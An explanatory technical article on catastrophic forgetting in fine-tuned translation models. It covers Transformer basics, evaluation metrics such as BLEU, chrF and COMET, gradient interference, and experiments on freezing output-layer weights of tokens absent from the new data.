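# Catastrophic forgetting and representation drift in fine-tuned translation models

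## Translation models, fine-tuning and forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier ability in a neural network, caused by training it on new data. In machine translation it usually follows fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Suppose a company takes a model that translates between a hundred languages and fine-tunes it on German and Czech contracts. The model gets better at translating those contracts, but its translations into Indonesian, which was not in the new data, may come out garbled or in the wrong language. Fine-tuning also changes the vectors that the network computes internally for a given sentence, which is called representation drift. Someone diagnosing a damaged model can measure both the lost quality and the drift, and wants to know how they are related.

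### From source sentence to translation

A translation model works on tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a common word, a piece of a rarer word, a single character or a punctuation mark. A common way to build the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in the training text. Splitting words into pieces lets the model handle words that never occurred in its training text. In a toy example from Kocmi, Macháček and Bojar's *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2021), a vocabulary built from *lower*, *lowest*, *newer* and *widest* splits the new word *newest* into *n*, *e*, *we* and *st*.

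The model replaces each token with a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The vector that a layer computes for a token is that token's representation at that layer. Nearly all current models follow the Transformer design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their first version used vectors of 512 numbers. The main operation in a layer is attention, which mixes information between positions in the sentence. For every position the layer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one position with the keys of all the others, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

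$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the numbers in a workable range. In the sentence "The kitten crawled over the room because it was hungry," attention adds information from *kitten* to the representation of *it*. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their result to the existing vector, so a representation changes incrementally from layer to layer.

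Dedicated translation models have two such stacks. The encoder processes the whole source sentence at once and ends with one vector per source token. The decoder produces the translation one token at a time, using the tokens produced so far as input at each step. Its layers contain an additional operation, cross-attention, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. The content of the source sentence reaches the translation only through cross-attention, so the encoder's output is an obvious place to look for damage.

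To choose the next token, the model takes the decoder's final representation $h$ and multiplies it by a last matrix, the output layer, which has one row $w_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary. The product $s_k = w_k \cdot h$ is the score of token $k$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. Adding ten to all three scores would change nothing, because only the differences between scores matter. The program appends the most probable token to the translation and repeats until the model produces an end marker. Alternatively, it can extend several good partial translations at once. In the model of Vaswani and colleagues, the output layer and the table of starting vectors share the same weights, so training that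 changes how likely the model is to output a word also changes how it represents that word as input.

A large language model has the same last step but a simpler architecture, a single decoder stack without cross-attention. *Beyond Decoder-only* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs. In a language model, the prompt, the source sentence and the translation form a single sequence, and the model translates by continuing it. The model draws on the source through ordinary attention to earlier positions. Each source token's representation depends only on the token itself and those before it, whereas an encoder's representation of the same token depends on the entire sentence.

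In 2023, 16 of the 17 entrants to WMT, the field's annual translation contest, still used the older encoder-decoder design, according to *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024). In 2025, Luo and colleagues wrote that most of the field had turned to language models.

Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models also differ in what their representations contain. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Language Transfer Capability of Decoder-only Architecture in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of model on talks in 19 languages and scored, layer by layer, whether the representation of a source sentence was closer to the source language or the target language. By the end of the encoder, the encoder-decoder's representation was closer to the target language, whereas in the decoder-only models it stayed closer to the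 source language. These were small models trained from scratch on translations alone, so the result may not hold for a language model pretrained on trillions of words of general text. Still, it suggests that drift in an encoder is hard to compare with drift in a language model's middle layer, because the two designs represent the source sentence differently.

### One model, many languages

Using a separate model for each translation direction soon becomes unmanageable, since $n$ languages make $n(n-1)$ directions. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained one network on many directions by adding an artificial token before the source sentence to mark the target language, such as "into Spanish", and changing nothing else. The model could also translate in directions for which it had no training examples, such as Portuguese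 to Spanish after training on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish.

A language token identifies the source or target language for a translation model, and its position varies between models. *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (Fan, Bhosale and colleagues, 2020) introduced M2M-100, which covers the 9,900 directions among a hundred languages. Its encoder receives a token for the source language, and its decoder receives one for the target language. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) kept this arrangement because it gave better results in directions without training data and only slightly worse results in the others. Language models need no special token because a written instruction can name the languages. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (Liu and Niehues, 2025),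 the prompt is an instruction to translate the given sentence from one named language to another.

All the languages in such a model share the same weights, so training that improves one can worsen another. Johnson and colleagues observed this without any fine-tuning. They trained one model to translate English into both German and French, and compared it with two single-language models of the same size on BLEU, a 0-to-100 score of word overlap with a human translation. When they repeated the scarcer German data until it matched the French, German gained 0.3 points and French lost 2.1. When they left the data in its natural proportions, German lost 2.1 points and French lost 0.8. The mixture of training data determined which language lost more. Fine-tuning on a few languages changes that mixture much more, because it reduces the share of every other language to zero.

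Languages share some parts of a translation network more than others. The largest model of Costa-jussà and colleagues has layers with several sub-networks, and a small gate sends each token to two of them. In the last encoder layers, nearly all languages used the same sub-networks. In the last decoder layers, related languages used the same sub-networks and unrelated languages used different ones. Most translation models have no such gates and use all their weights for every language.

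Four families of openly released models recur in the research on forgetting:

- M2M-124 is an encoder-decoder that extends M2M-100 to 124 languages; *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) presented it in versions of 175 and 615 million parameters (adjustable weights).
- NLLB-200 is Meta's encoder-decoder for 200 languages, and *No Language Left Behind* (2022) added smaller versions that more people can afford to run.
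- Llama is Meta's family of general language models, all decoder-only; the third generation runs from 1 to 405 billion parameters, according to the review *LLMs4All* (2025).
- Qwen is Alibaba's family of general language models, also decoder-only; Liu and Niehues fine-tuned versions with half a billion and seven billion parameters.

These are small models by present standards, and Liu and Niehues leave open how forgetting behaves at larger sizes.

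### Fine-tuning, in full and with LoRA

Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the correct next token. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from an already trained model and uses different data. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices beside them. Where the model had a weight matrix $W$, it now uses

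$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

in which $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. Take a square matrix with 4,096 rows. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of its 16.8 million entries. With $r = 8$, the value Liu and Niehues used, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers in its place, about 0.4% as many. This saves a great deal of memory, and whoever removes the added matrices gets the old model back exactly. It is tempting to conclude that a LoRA model cannot forget. But as long as the additions are in place the model computes with $W'$, and its representations and translations can go wrong just as they can after full fine-tuning. In their experiments Liu and Niehues found about as much forgetting with one method as with the other.

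People fine-tune translation models mostly to adapt them to a new domain or to improve a few chosen languages. Domains such as medicine, law and software manuals differ in terminology and style from the general text used in the original training. Costa-jussà and colleagues report that NLLB-200 adapts to new domains with small amounts of good data. To improve particular languages, Liu and Niehues trained M2M-124 on 54 million sentence pairs between English and three Southeast Asian languages (Javanese, Malay and Tagalog). Those pairs cover six translation directions, out of the 15,252 that a model of 124 languages covers in principle. The two goals often overlap, since a hospital or law firm that has translated text to train on usually has it in only a few languages.

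### Forgetting and drift

The term catastrophic forgetting goes back to psychology. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who were testing neural networks as models of human memory, trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single pass through the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. Its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 also got worse, even though those problems were in both sets. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff found the same kind of loss in models of recognition memory, in large networks as well as small ones. This is a version of the stability-plasticity dilemma. A system that changes readily with new information tends to overwrite the old, while one that resists change has trouble learning. A lookup table, for example, is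 perfectly stable but cannot generalise beyond its entries.

McCloskey and Cohen also noticed that the loss was catastrophic only when the network trained on the two sets one after the other, rather than together. Johnson and colleagues mixed language pairs within each batch of training sentences, which they described as a simple guard against forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks this guard because it trains on the new data alone. The order of the data can do harm even within one corpus. Kocmi and colleagues describe a pre-Transformer English–Czech model trained in one pass over 48.6 million sentence pairs, sorted from long to short. As the sentences got shorter, the model lost its ability to produce long ones.

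Researchers also use "catastrophic forgetting" for losses smaller than the name suggests. Liu and Niehues define it as a substantial loss of ability, but in their plots of quality before and after fine-tuning, they count any translation direction whose score falls as forgetting. A report of catastrophic forgetting is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the loss.

Engineers can measure representation drift by running the same sentences through the model from before and after fine-tuning and comparing the vectors at a given layer. This requires neither translation output nor human reference translations, which is useful for a model with thousands of translation directions, many of them between languages with little good test material. If drift were a reliable gauge of forgetting, a few hundred sentences in each language would be enough to show where translation had probably worsened.

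The amount of representation drift may not reliably show how much translation quality a model has lost, or in which languages. Fine-tuning may move the representations at one layer a long way and adjust the next layers to match, leaving the translations unchanged. A small movement may be enough to raise a wrong token's score above the right one's, or to switch the output from Indonesian to English at the first word. An average over all languages may also hide one language whose representations have moved much further than the rest.

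## Measuring the loss of translation quality in each language

To measure forgetting, an evaluator translates the same test sentences with the model from before and after fine-tuning and compares the scores for each translation direction. The earlier version, usually the released model that was fine-tuned, is the reference model. This reference should stay the same through later rounds of training, because comparing each round only with the one before makes a series of small losses look harmless. The evaluator should also use the same prompt, decoding method and scoring software for both versions.

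### Test sets and groups of directions

Someone who fine-tuned a model on German contracts needs test sets for the kinds of text the model handled before, such as news or conversation. These should include German, since German news can get worse while German contracts get better. For other languages the usual choice is FLORES, which contains the same sentences in every language it covers, so any two languages form a test set. General sentences miss some faults, and the organisers of the test-suite track at WMT (2025) warn that serious errors can get "hidden in the average". They invite small sets of sentences that each test for a single problem.

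Testing M2M-124 on a thousand sentences in every direction would take about 15 million translations. Most evaluations therefore sample from groups of directions. Liu and Niehues define these groups by what the fine-tuning data contained. The examples come from their model trained to translate between English and Javanese, Malay and Tagalog.

| Group | Fine-tuning data contained | Example | Directions tested |
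|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | this direction | English to Malay | 6 |
| Unseen pair | both languages, but not together | Javanese to Tagalog | 6 |
| Unseen source | only the target language | Indonesian to Malay | 4 |
| Unseen target | only the source language | Tagalog to Indonesian | 4 |

Liu and Niehues left out directions in which neither language occurs in the new data, because preliminary experiments consistently showed severe losses there. A diagnosis of a real model should include these directions. If the fine-tuning data covers four of 124 languages, they make up 14,280 of the 15,252 directions, or 94%. Training in only one direction creates another case, the reverse direction, which should have its own row in the results. After English-to-Hindi training, for example, Hindi-to-English involves two languages from the new data, but with source and target swapped.

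### What BLEU, chrF and COMET compute

BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. For each length $n$ from one to four words, $p_n$ is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100\cdot\min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the translation and $r$ that of the reference, so the first factor penalises translations that are too short. Suppose the reference is "The tenant pays the rent monthly" and the model writes "The tenant pays rent every month". Four of its six words match, as do two of its five word pairs and one of its four triples, but none of its three four-word sequences. The formula therefore gives it a BLEU of zero, although the translation is correct. Scoring tools reduce this problem by counting matches over the whole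 test set, but BLEU still penalises good wording that differs from the reference. A fine-tuned model therefore loses points when only its word choice has changed, as well as when its translations have become worse.

chrF compares sequences of one to six characters. If $P$ is the average share of the translation's sequences that occur in the reference, and $R$ the average share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation, the usual version is

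$$\text{chrF} = 100\cdot\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

which gives more weight to $R$. *Month* now gets credit against *monthly*. This helps in languages such as Tamil and Telugu, whose words take many endings and seldom match exactly. It also means that any text in the right alphabet gets some points.

COMET-22, the main metric of Liu and Niehues, is a neural network that turns the source, the translation and the reference into vectors and predicts the score a human rater would give, on a scale from 0 to 1 that many papers multiply by 100. It was trained mostly on human ratings from past WMT contests. It can recognise a good paraphrase, but it also has faults that counting methods lack. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues measured several of them in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024). An empty translation from English to German scored 0.335 on average, against 0.837 for a real system. The same Chinese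 translations scored 0.911 with an obsolete version of the software and 0.862 with a current one, a drop that could be mistaken for forgetting if the score from before fine-tuning came from an old paper.

The level of COMET scores also depends on the ratings used to train the metric. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained it without the lowest-rated quarter of its English–German examples, its average score for the same German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. A score of 0.80 may therefore indicate different quality in Czech than in Hindi, and only changes in score within one translation direction can be interpreted reliably.

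Recent evaluations have made it harder to choose among BLEU, chrF and COMET. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) compares automatic scores with human ones for 14 language pairs. In ranking whole systems, chrF agreed with human raters better than COMET-22 did (0.789 against 0.709, where 1 is full agreement), with BLEU at 0.770. Earlier contests had favoured trained metrics such as COMET. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain the reversal, though they point to harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages. Some competing systems had also been tuned towards metrics like COMET. Without those systems, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and chrF barely changed, at 0.786. Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with a metric that played any role in its training, which includes using COMET to filter the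 fine-tuning data.

String-based scores depend on the quality of the reference translation. The agreement of BLEU and chrF with human raters was about 0.15 lower for language pairs with poor references than for those with good ones, while that of COMET-22 was 0.04 lower. General language models prompted to act as judges do not need a reference. GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on whole systems, 0.849, but was less reliable than chrF on single segments. The 2026 programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the metric findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", along with a paper on how COMET's tokeniser biases its scores between Indic scripts. At present, it is sensible to report both chrF and COMET and to look closely at any translation direction where they disagree.

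### Output in the wrong language

COMET can give far too high a score to off-target output, meaning translations in the wrong language. Zouhar and colleagues took one online service's Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese translations of the same English sentences and swapped them. When the target language was Russian, the Russian translations scored 0.853, the Ukrainian ones 0.797 and the Chinese ones 0.536, while random fluent Russian sentences scored 0.463. By these figures, a model that wrote half of its Russian translations in Ukrainian would lose only 0.028 points on average. The version of COMET that works without a reference has no information about which language was wanted.

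Liu and Niehues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 117,000 sentence pairs between English and five other languages, then tested it on the 20 unseen pairs among those five, such as German to Czech. COMET fell by a seemingly moderate amount, from 63.8 to 57.2, but the share of translations in the correct language dropped from 85.1% to 22.1%, and BLEU from 10.9 to 4.4.

Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language identification program on every translation and setting the score of wrong-language and empty output to zero before averaging. Reporting the share of correct-language output separately is also useful, because a model that writes good German when asked for Czech needs a different fix from one that writes bad Czech. The program itself makes mistakes, especially on short sentences and closely related languages. Running it on the human reference translations gives its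 error rate.

Output in the wrong dialect or script is harder to detect. At WMT25 some systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic letters, and the automatic filter let them through to the human raters. Lavie and colleagues then tested how well each metric could identify translations that a human had rated below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of bad translations found with the share of flagged translations that were bad. On Serbian a second human rater reached 86%, COMET-22 42% and chrF 17%. On Egyptian Arabic COMET-22 reached 79%, but a control metric given only the source sentence reached 76%. Counting the characters that belong to the expected alphabet is a simple extra check for scripts, but checking the dialect still mostly requires a human reader.

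### An example with four Indian languages

Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, applied full fine-tuning to Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, one translation direction at a time. The English–Hindi data came to 10.1 million sentence pairs. They did this in order to merge the resulting models, but they also tested each model on languages outside its training data, using FLORES. These are the chrF scores of the two Hindi models:

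| | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English, before | 27.97 | 23.54 | 24.12 | 15.78 | 22.85 |
| From English, after English-to-Hindi training | 54.47 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 14.02 |
| Into English, before | 43.29 | 39.08 | 21.26 | 24.76 | 32.10 |
| Into English, after Hindi-to-English training | 62.21 | 45.43 | 15.36 | 23.01 | 36.50 |

English-to-Hindi training nearly doubled the Hindi chrF score but reduced chrF to below 1 in the other three directions, whose target languages were not in the training data. A chrF below 1 means that the output shares almost no characters with the reference, probably because the model was writing in Hindi, whose script differs from the other three. Running language identification on the outputs would test this. Average chrF fell by about nine points, which understates the loss. The loss is not visible at all in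 average BLEU, which rose from 2.32 to 7.59 because Hindi gained 23 points and the other languages had scores near zero before training.

In the other direction, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu are unseen source languages. Bengali gained more than six points without any Bengali in the training data, while Tamil lost almost six. The average rose by 4.4 points, so reporting only the average would hide the loss in Tamil.

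Averaging a metric's scores across languages is questionable even when translation quality doesn't collapse in any one language. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a study of nine metrics, found that the averaged scores disagree with human judgment and that the metrics are biased between languages. It proposes putting the score distributions of different languages on a common scale before averaging.

Low starting scores make percentages misleading. English-to-Telugu BLEU fell from 0.60 to 0.40, a loss of one third, but the translations were already useless. Tamil to English lost 28% of its chrF and 78% of its BLEU, so the size of the relative loss depends mostly on the metric. Even its starting chrF of 21.26 may mean very little. In a second experiment, Gain and colleagues trained the same base model from English into German, and its French translations then scored 20.95 chrF and 1.71 BLEU. Those translations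 were probably in German. If so, text in the wrong language can score about 21 chrF when both languages use the Latin alphabet, and Tamil to English started near the bottom of the usable scale.

The French result is the clearer case of forgetting because the reference model could translate into French, with a chrF of 59.35 and a BLEU of 34.06. A report should give the scores before and after fine-tuning as well as the percentage change, and should list separately the translation directions in which the reference model was already failing.

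### Noise, repeated training and human checks

A model's score depends partly on which sentences are in the test set, and paired bootstrap resampling estimates how much. A program draws sentences at random from the test set, with repeats, to make a new set of the same size, then scores the original and fine-tuned models on it. It repeats this about a thousand times. If the fine-tuned model scores lower in nearly all the draws, the choice of sentences is unlikely to explain the loss. Even if fine-tuning had changed nothing, a 5% significance level would flag about 760 of M2M-124's 15,252 translation directions by chance, so an evaluator who tests many directions needs a stricter threshold.

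A statistically significant loss may still be too small for human ratings to confirm. Lavie and colleagues estimated that two systems must differ by 3.0 points of BLEU, 2.8 of chrF or 0.017 of COMET-22 for an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly. They stress that these thresholds do not replace significance tests or human evaluation. By this rough standard, the loss of 5.9 chrF points from Tamil is probably real, but the loss of 1.75 from Telugu may not be.

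Resampling the test set does not measure how much results vary between training runs. The random seed determines, among other things, the order of the training data, so a different seed gives a somewhat different model. Gain and colleagues used a single seed. That hardly matters for a fall from 23.54 to 0.57, but it does for a change of one or two points. For changes that small, three to five training runs with different seeds would show whether the same languages lose quality each time.

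The last check is to have people read the translations. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, state that human evaluation is more reliable than their automatic ranking and will supersede it. The metric evaluation at WMT (2026) again uses human scores as its standard. In the method that WMT used for most languages in 2025, an annotator marks each error in the text and then gives a score from 0 to 100, where 33 means flawed and 66 good. A team with one reader per language can do the same with fifty sentences, mixing translations from before and after fine-tuning so that the reader does not know which model produced each one. It is most useful to start with the translation directions where the metrics disagree or the scores are close to the threshold, because a result such as a chrF of 0.57 is clear without human scores.

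## Why training on new text damages old translations

A translation model uses one set of weights for its languages and domains, and fine-tuning adjusts those weights to reduce the loss on the new data. This loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of the new translations, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. It contains no term for the old data, so fine-tuning on German contracts will make a change that slightly improves their translation even if it ruins Indonesian translation.

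### How one update changes the old loss

The gradient of a loss has one number for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Plain gradient descent moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the new loss, $g_{\text{new}}$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To a first approximation the old loss then changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

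The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights and the old gradient is (1, 2). If the new gradient is (−2, 0.5), the dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, and the old loss rises by $\eta$. If the new gradient is (3, −1), the dot product is 3 − 2 = 1, and the old loss falls by $\eta$. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) calls the harmful case interference and the helpful one transfer. Both depend on shared weights, so giving every language its own weights would prevent interference but also remove the help that languages with little data get from the others.

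Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested whether the dot product identifies what a model forgets in question answering. They trained five small language models on the questions each had got wrong, then retested the ones it had got right. Among the retested questions with a negative dot product, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 forgot 36.0% of the most negative third and 0.9% of the third closest to zero on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The gap was large in nearly all of the twenty combinations of model and test, although it almost vanished for one Llama model on medical questions (12.6% against 11.1%). Typically, 50–75% of a network's weights contributed to a negative dot product, and the rest offset only part of it.

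Languages can conflict in the same way. *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (2020) examined models trained on two languages at once, though not to translate. Early in training, the gradients for English had negative similarity with those for both Arabic and French, and the conflict was worse for Arabic, the more distant language. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives more direct evidence for translation. Ordinary fine-tuning on translation lowered Qwen3-8B's average score for translating into English from 85.4 to 83.4, while a training method that reduces conflicts between gradients raised it to 86.7. Balancing the training data instead gave nearly the same results as ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that conflicting gradients did more harm than uneven data.

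The dot product of the two gradients gives the right answer only for plain gradient descent. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep a running average of each weight's gradient, $\hat m$, and of its square, $\hat v$. Leaving aside AdamW's slight shrinking of the weights, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, by default $10^{-8}$. If a weight's gradient stays about the same from step to step, the fraction is close to +1 or −1, so the weight moves by about $\eta$ whether its gradient is large or small. For any update direction $u$, the change in the old loss is about $-\eta\, g_{\text{old}}\cdot u$, the more general form in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026). In the example with two weights, a steady gradient of (−2, 0.5) gives the Adam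 direction (−1, 1), whose dot product with (1, 2) is +1. The old loss now falls instead of rising. The gradient (3, −1) gives (1, −1) and a dot product of −1, so here the old loss rises. An engineer who wants to estimate interference should therefore use the optimizer's actual update.

Even then the estimate holds only for small changes. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, fine-tuned language models with LoRA and measured how small changes in the weights affected each protected fact's margin (the score of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival). Their first-order estimates correlated with the measured changes at 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting built on these estimates failed on new data. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any at which they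 had checked the estimates. With Adam, the estimates stopped scaling properly after about ten steps. The estimates did identify some safe facts. In 1,436 cases, a fact's sensitivity to the weights shifted too little during a trial run to use up its margin, and the models never forgot any of these facts. Those runs lasted 40 or 80 steps without Adam, whereas fine-tuning a translation model often takes thousands. Gradients at the start of fine-tuning can be used to predict how the first steps will affect the old data, but they poorly predict how the finished model will perform on it.

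### Words that the new data lacks

In the output layer, interference has a pattern that holds throughout training. If $y$ is the correct token and $h$ the decoder's final representation, the gradient for the row $w_k$ of token $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \left(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\right)h$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%, if the first token is correct, the factors in front of $h$ are −0.13, +0.12 and +0.02, so gradient descent raises the score of the first token and lowers the other two. It raises a token's score only where that token is correct, so a token that never occurs in the new data has its score lowered at every position. When a company fine-tunes on German and Czech contracts, each German or Czech word in the translations lowers the scores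 of all the Indonesian words that don't appear in the contracts.

With plain gradient descent this push would be harmless for most absent words, because it is proportional to $p_k$. A token with a probability of one in a million would hardly move. Adam removes this protection. The gradient for an absent token is tiny but steady, since $p_k$ is always positive and the vectors $h$ at different positions have a component in common. Adam therefore turns it into a nearly full step, unless $\varepsilon$ is large enough to prevent it:

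| Size of a steady gradient | Step with $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ | Step with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 $\eta$ | 0.99 $\eta$ |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 $\eta$ | 0.01 $\eta$ |

The input embedding table stores a vector for each token. A token's vector gets a gradient only when the token occurs in the text, so the vectors of absent words don't change. If the model uses the same table for its output layer, gradients from the output layer change the vectors of absent words too.

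### Freezing experiments on language models

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, tested whether these absent words account for forgetting. They used general language models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters and did not measure translation. They continued training each model with AdamW, usually on 40 million tokens of Korean, and defined forgetting as the average rise in loss on older kinds of text such as English and computer code.

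For six of the models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, they divided the weights by location into the table of starting vectors, the output layer, and the body, which is everything in between. They also divided the weights into three bands by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, roughly the typical size of a weight's gradient. They then repeated the training many times, each time freezing one group at its original values. If forgetting shrinks when a group is frozen, that group's movement was necessary for part of the damage. Measuring how far weights have moved cannot establish this, because a weight can move a long way without doing harm.

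In five of the models, freezing the output-layer weights with the smallest gradients removed 31–51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean at least as well as without freezing. These weights belong mostly to tokens that are rare or absent in the Korean text. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 85,143 of the 151,936 vocabulary tokens never occurred as the correct next token. Freezing the starting vectors with similarly small gradients made almost no difference. Few weights in the body have such small gradients, so Han and colleagues froze an equal number of body weights as a control, which removed between 0.4% and 12.3% of the forgetting. The sixth model, Pythia-160M, broke down at the learning rate they had chosen, and freezing did not help. At a lower rate, it followed the same pattern as the others.

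Body weights also contributed to forgetting. Freezing those with larger gradients removed 57% of the forgetting in TinyLlama, compared with 37% for freezing the output layer. These shares can add up to more than 100% because freezing one group changes the effect of the others. But freezing these body weights reduced new learning by 13.5%, whereas freezing the output rows of missing tokens does not slow it.

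Han and colleagues can estimate the risk before training by counting tokens. Their measure, vocabulary deficiency, is the percentage of positions in the old test text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. The table gives forgetting as the rise in loss per token.

| New text | Vocabulary deficiency | Forgetting, Pythia-410M | Forgetting, Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
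| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 | 0.056 |
| Computer code | 55.9% | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 | 0.512 |

A rise of 0.657 means that the probability of the correct token fell on average to about 52% of its former value, and a rise of 0.043 means a fall to about 96%. Part of the jump between code and Korean comes from the higher learning rate in the Korean runs. When Han and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on code at the same rate as on Korean, forgetting was 0.325, which shrinks the gap from eightfold to twofold. The ranking held within each of three models, but across models the correlation between deficiency and forgetting was 0.60, below the threshold of 0.7 they had set in advance. Token counts can therefore help identify which of several datasets is riskiest for one model, but not predict how much that model will forget.

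Their remedy follows from the Adam formula. They raised $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output layer alone, which nearly stops updates to weights with tiny gradients and leaves training of the rest of the model unchanged. Averaged over two or three training runs, this removed 39.4–67.9% of the forgetting in seven of eight models, with no loss of new learning. Pythia-160M was again the exception, and the remedy worked there only at lower learning rates. But individual runs can vary a lot. In six runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds, the reduction ranged from 4.6% to 46.6%, and two of the runs learned much less Korean. Freezing the rows of all tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences worked about as well as raising $\varepsilon$, as did updating a row only when its token was in the current batch, so the benefit comes from keeping those rows still.

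LoRA leaves the output layer frozen by default. When Han and colleagues trained the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B alongside the LoRA matrices, forgetting rose from 0.121 to 2.820. Raising $\varepsilon$ for that layer reduced it to 0.252. The learning rate was ten times higher than in their full fine-tuning, which made the effect larger.

The results differed when Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions with answers. The models had already been trained on English, so the new data left few words without examples. Freezing the output layer removed only 2.7% and 0.3% of the forgetting in two Pythia models, and 11.6% in Qwen, which shares its output layer with the starting vectors. Freezing the feed-forward networks in the body removed 28–45%, but the models then learned up to 15% less. Here old and new abilities depend on the same weights, as in the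 question-answering experiments of Yang and colleagues. With KoAlpaca, a Korean counterpart, the output layer mattered again, and raising $\varepsilon$ there removed 30–43% of the forgetting. In Pythia-410M, however, freezing the attention weights removed 43% with almost no loss of learning, compared with 30% from raising $\varepsilon$. Han and colleagues leave open how much of the damage attention causes.

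### Which words translation models lose

In *Domain adapted machine translation*, Saunders and DeNeefe (2024) studied the same problem in dedicated translation models. They trained one encoder-decoder model from German to English on 43.9 million sentence pairs and another from English to Japanese on 22.4 million. They fine-tuned the German model separately on software, law, medicine, subtitles and the Koran, and the Japanese one on TED talks, Wikipedia articles about Kyoto and business conversations. They deliberately made each fine-tuning run long enough to cause forgetting, at 20,000 steps. They then tested the models on general text, mostly news.

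BLEU also falls when only the choice of words has changed, so Saunders and DeNeefe counted the words that a model used correctly before fine-tuning and no longer used afterwards. For each token in each reference sentence, let $R$ be its count in the reference. Let $O$ and $A$ be its counts in the translations by the original and the adapted model, neither counted beyond $R$. Their measure, ForgetGenUse, is

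$$\frac{\sum \max(O-A,\,0)}{\sum R}$$

with both sums running over all tokens and sentences. If the reference contains *billion* twice, and the original model wrote it twice but the adapted model only once, that adds 1 to the top sum. A word that both models missed adds nothing. Newly correct words cannot cancel out lost ones, as they can in BLEU.

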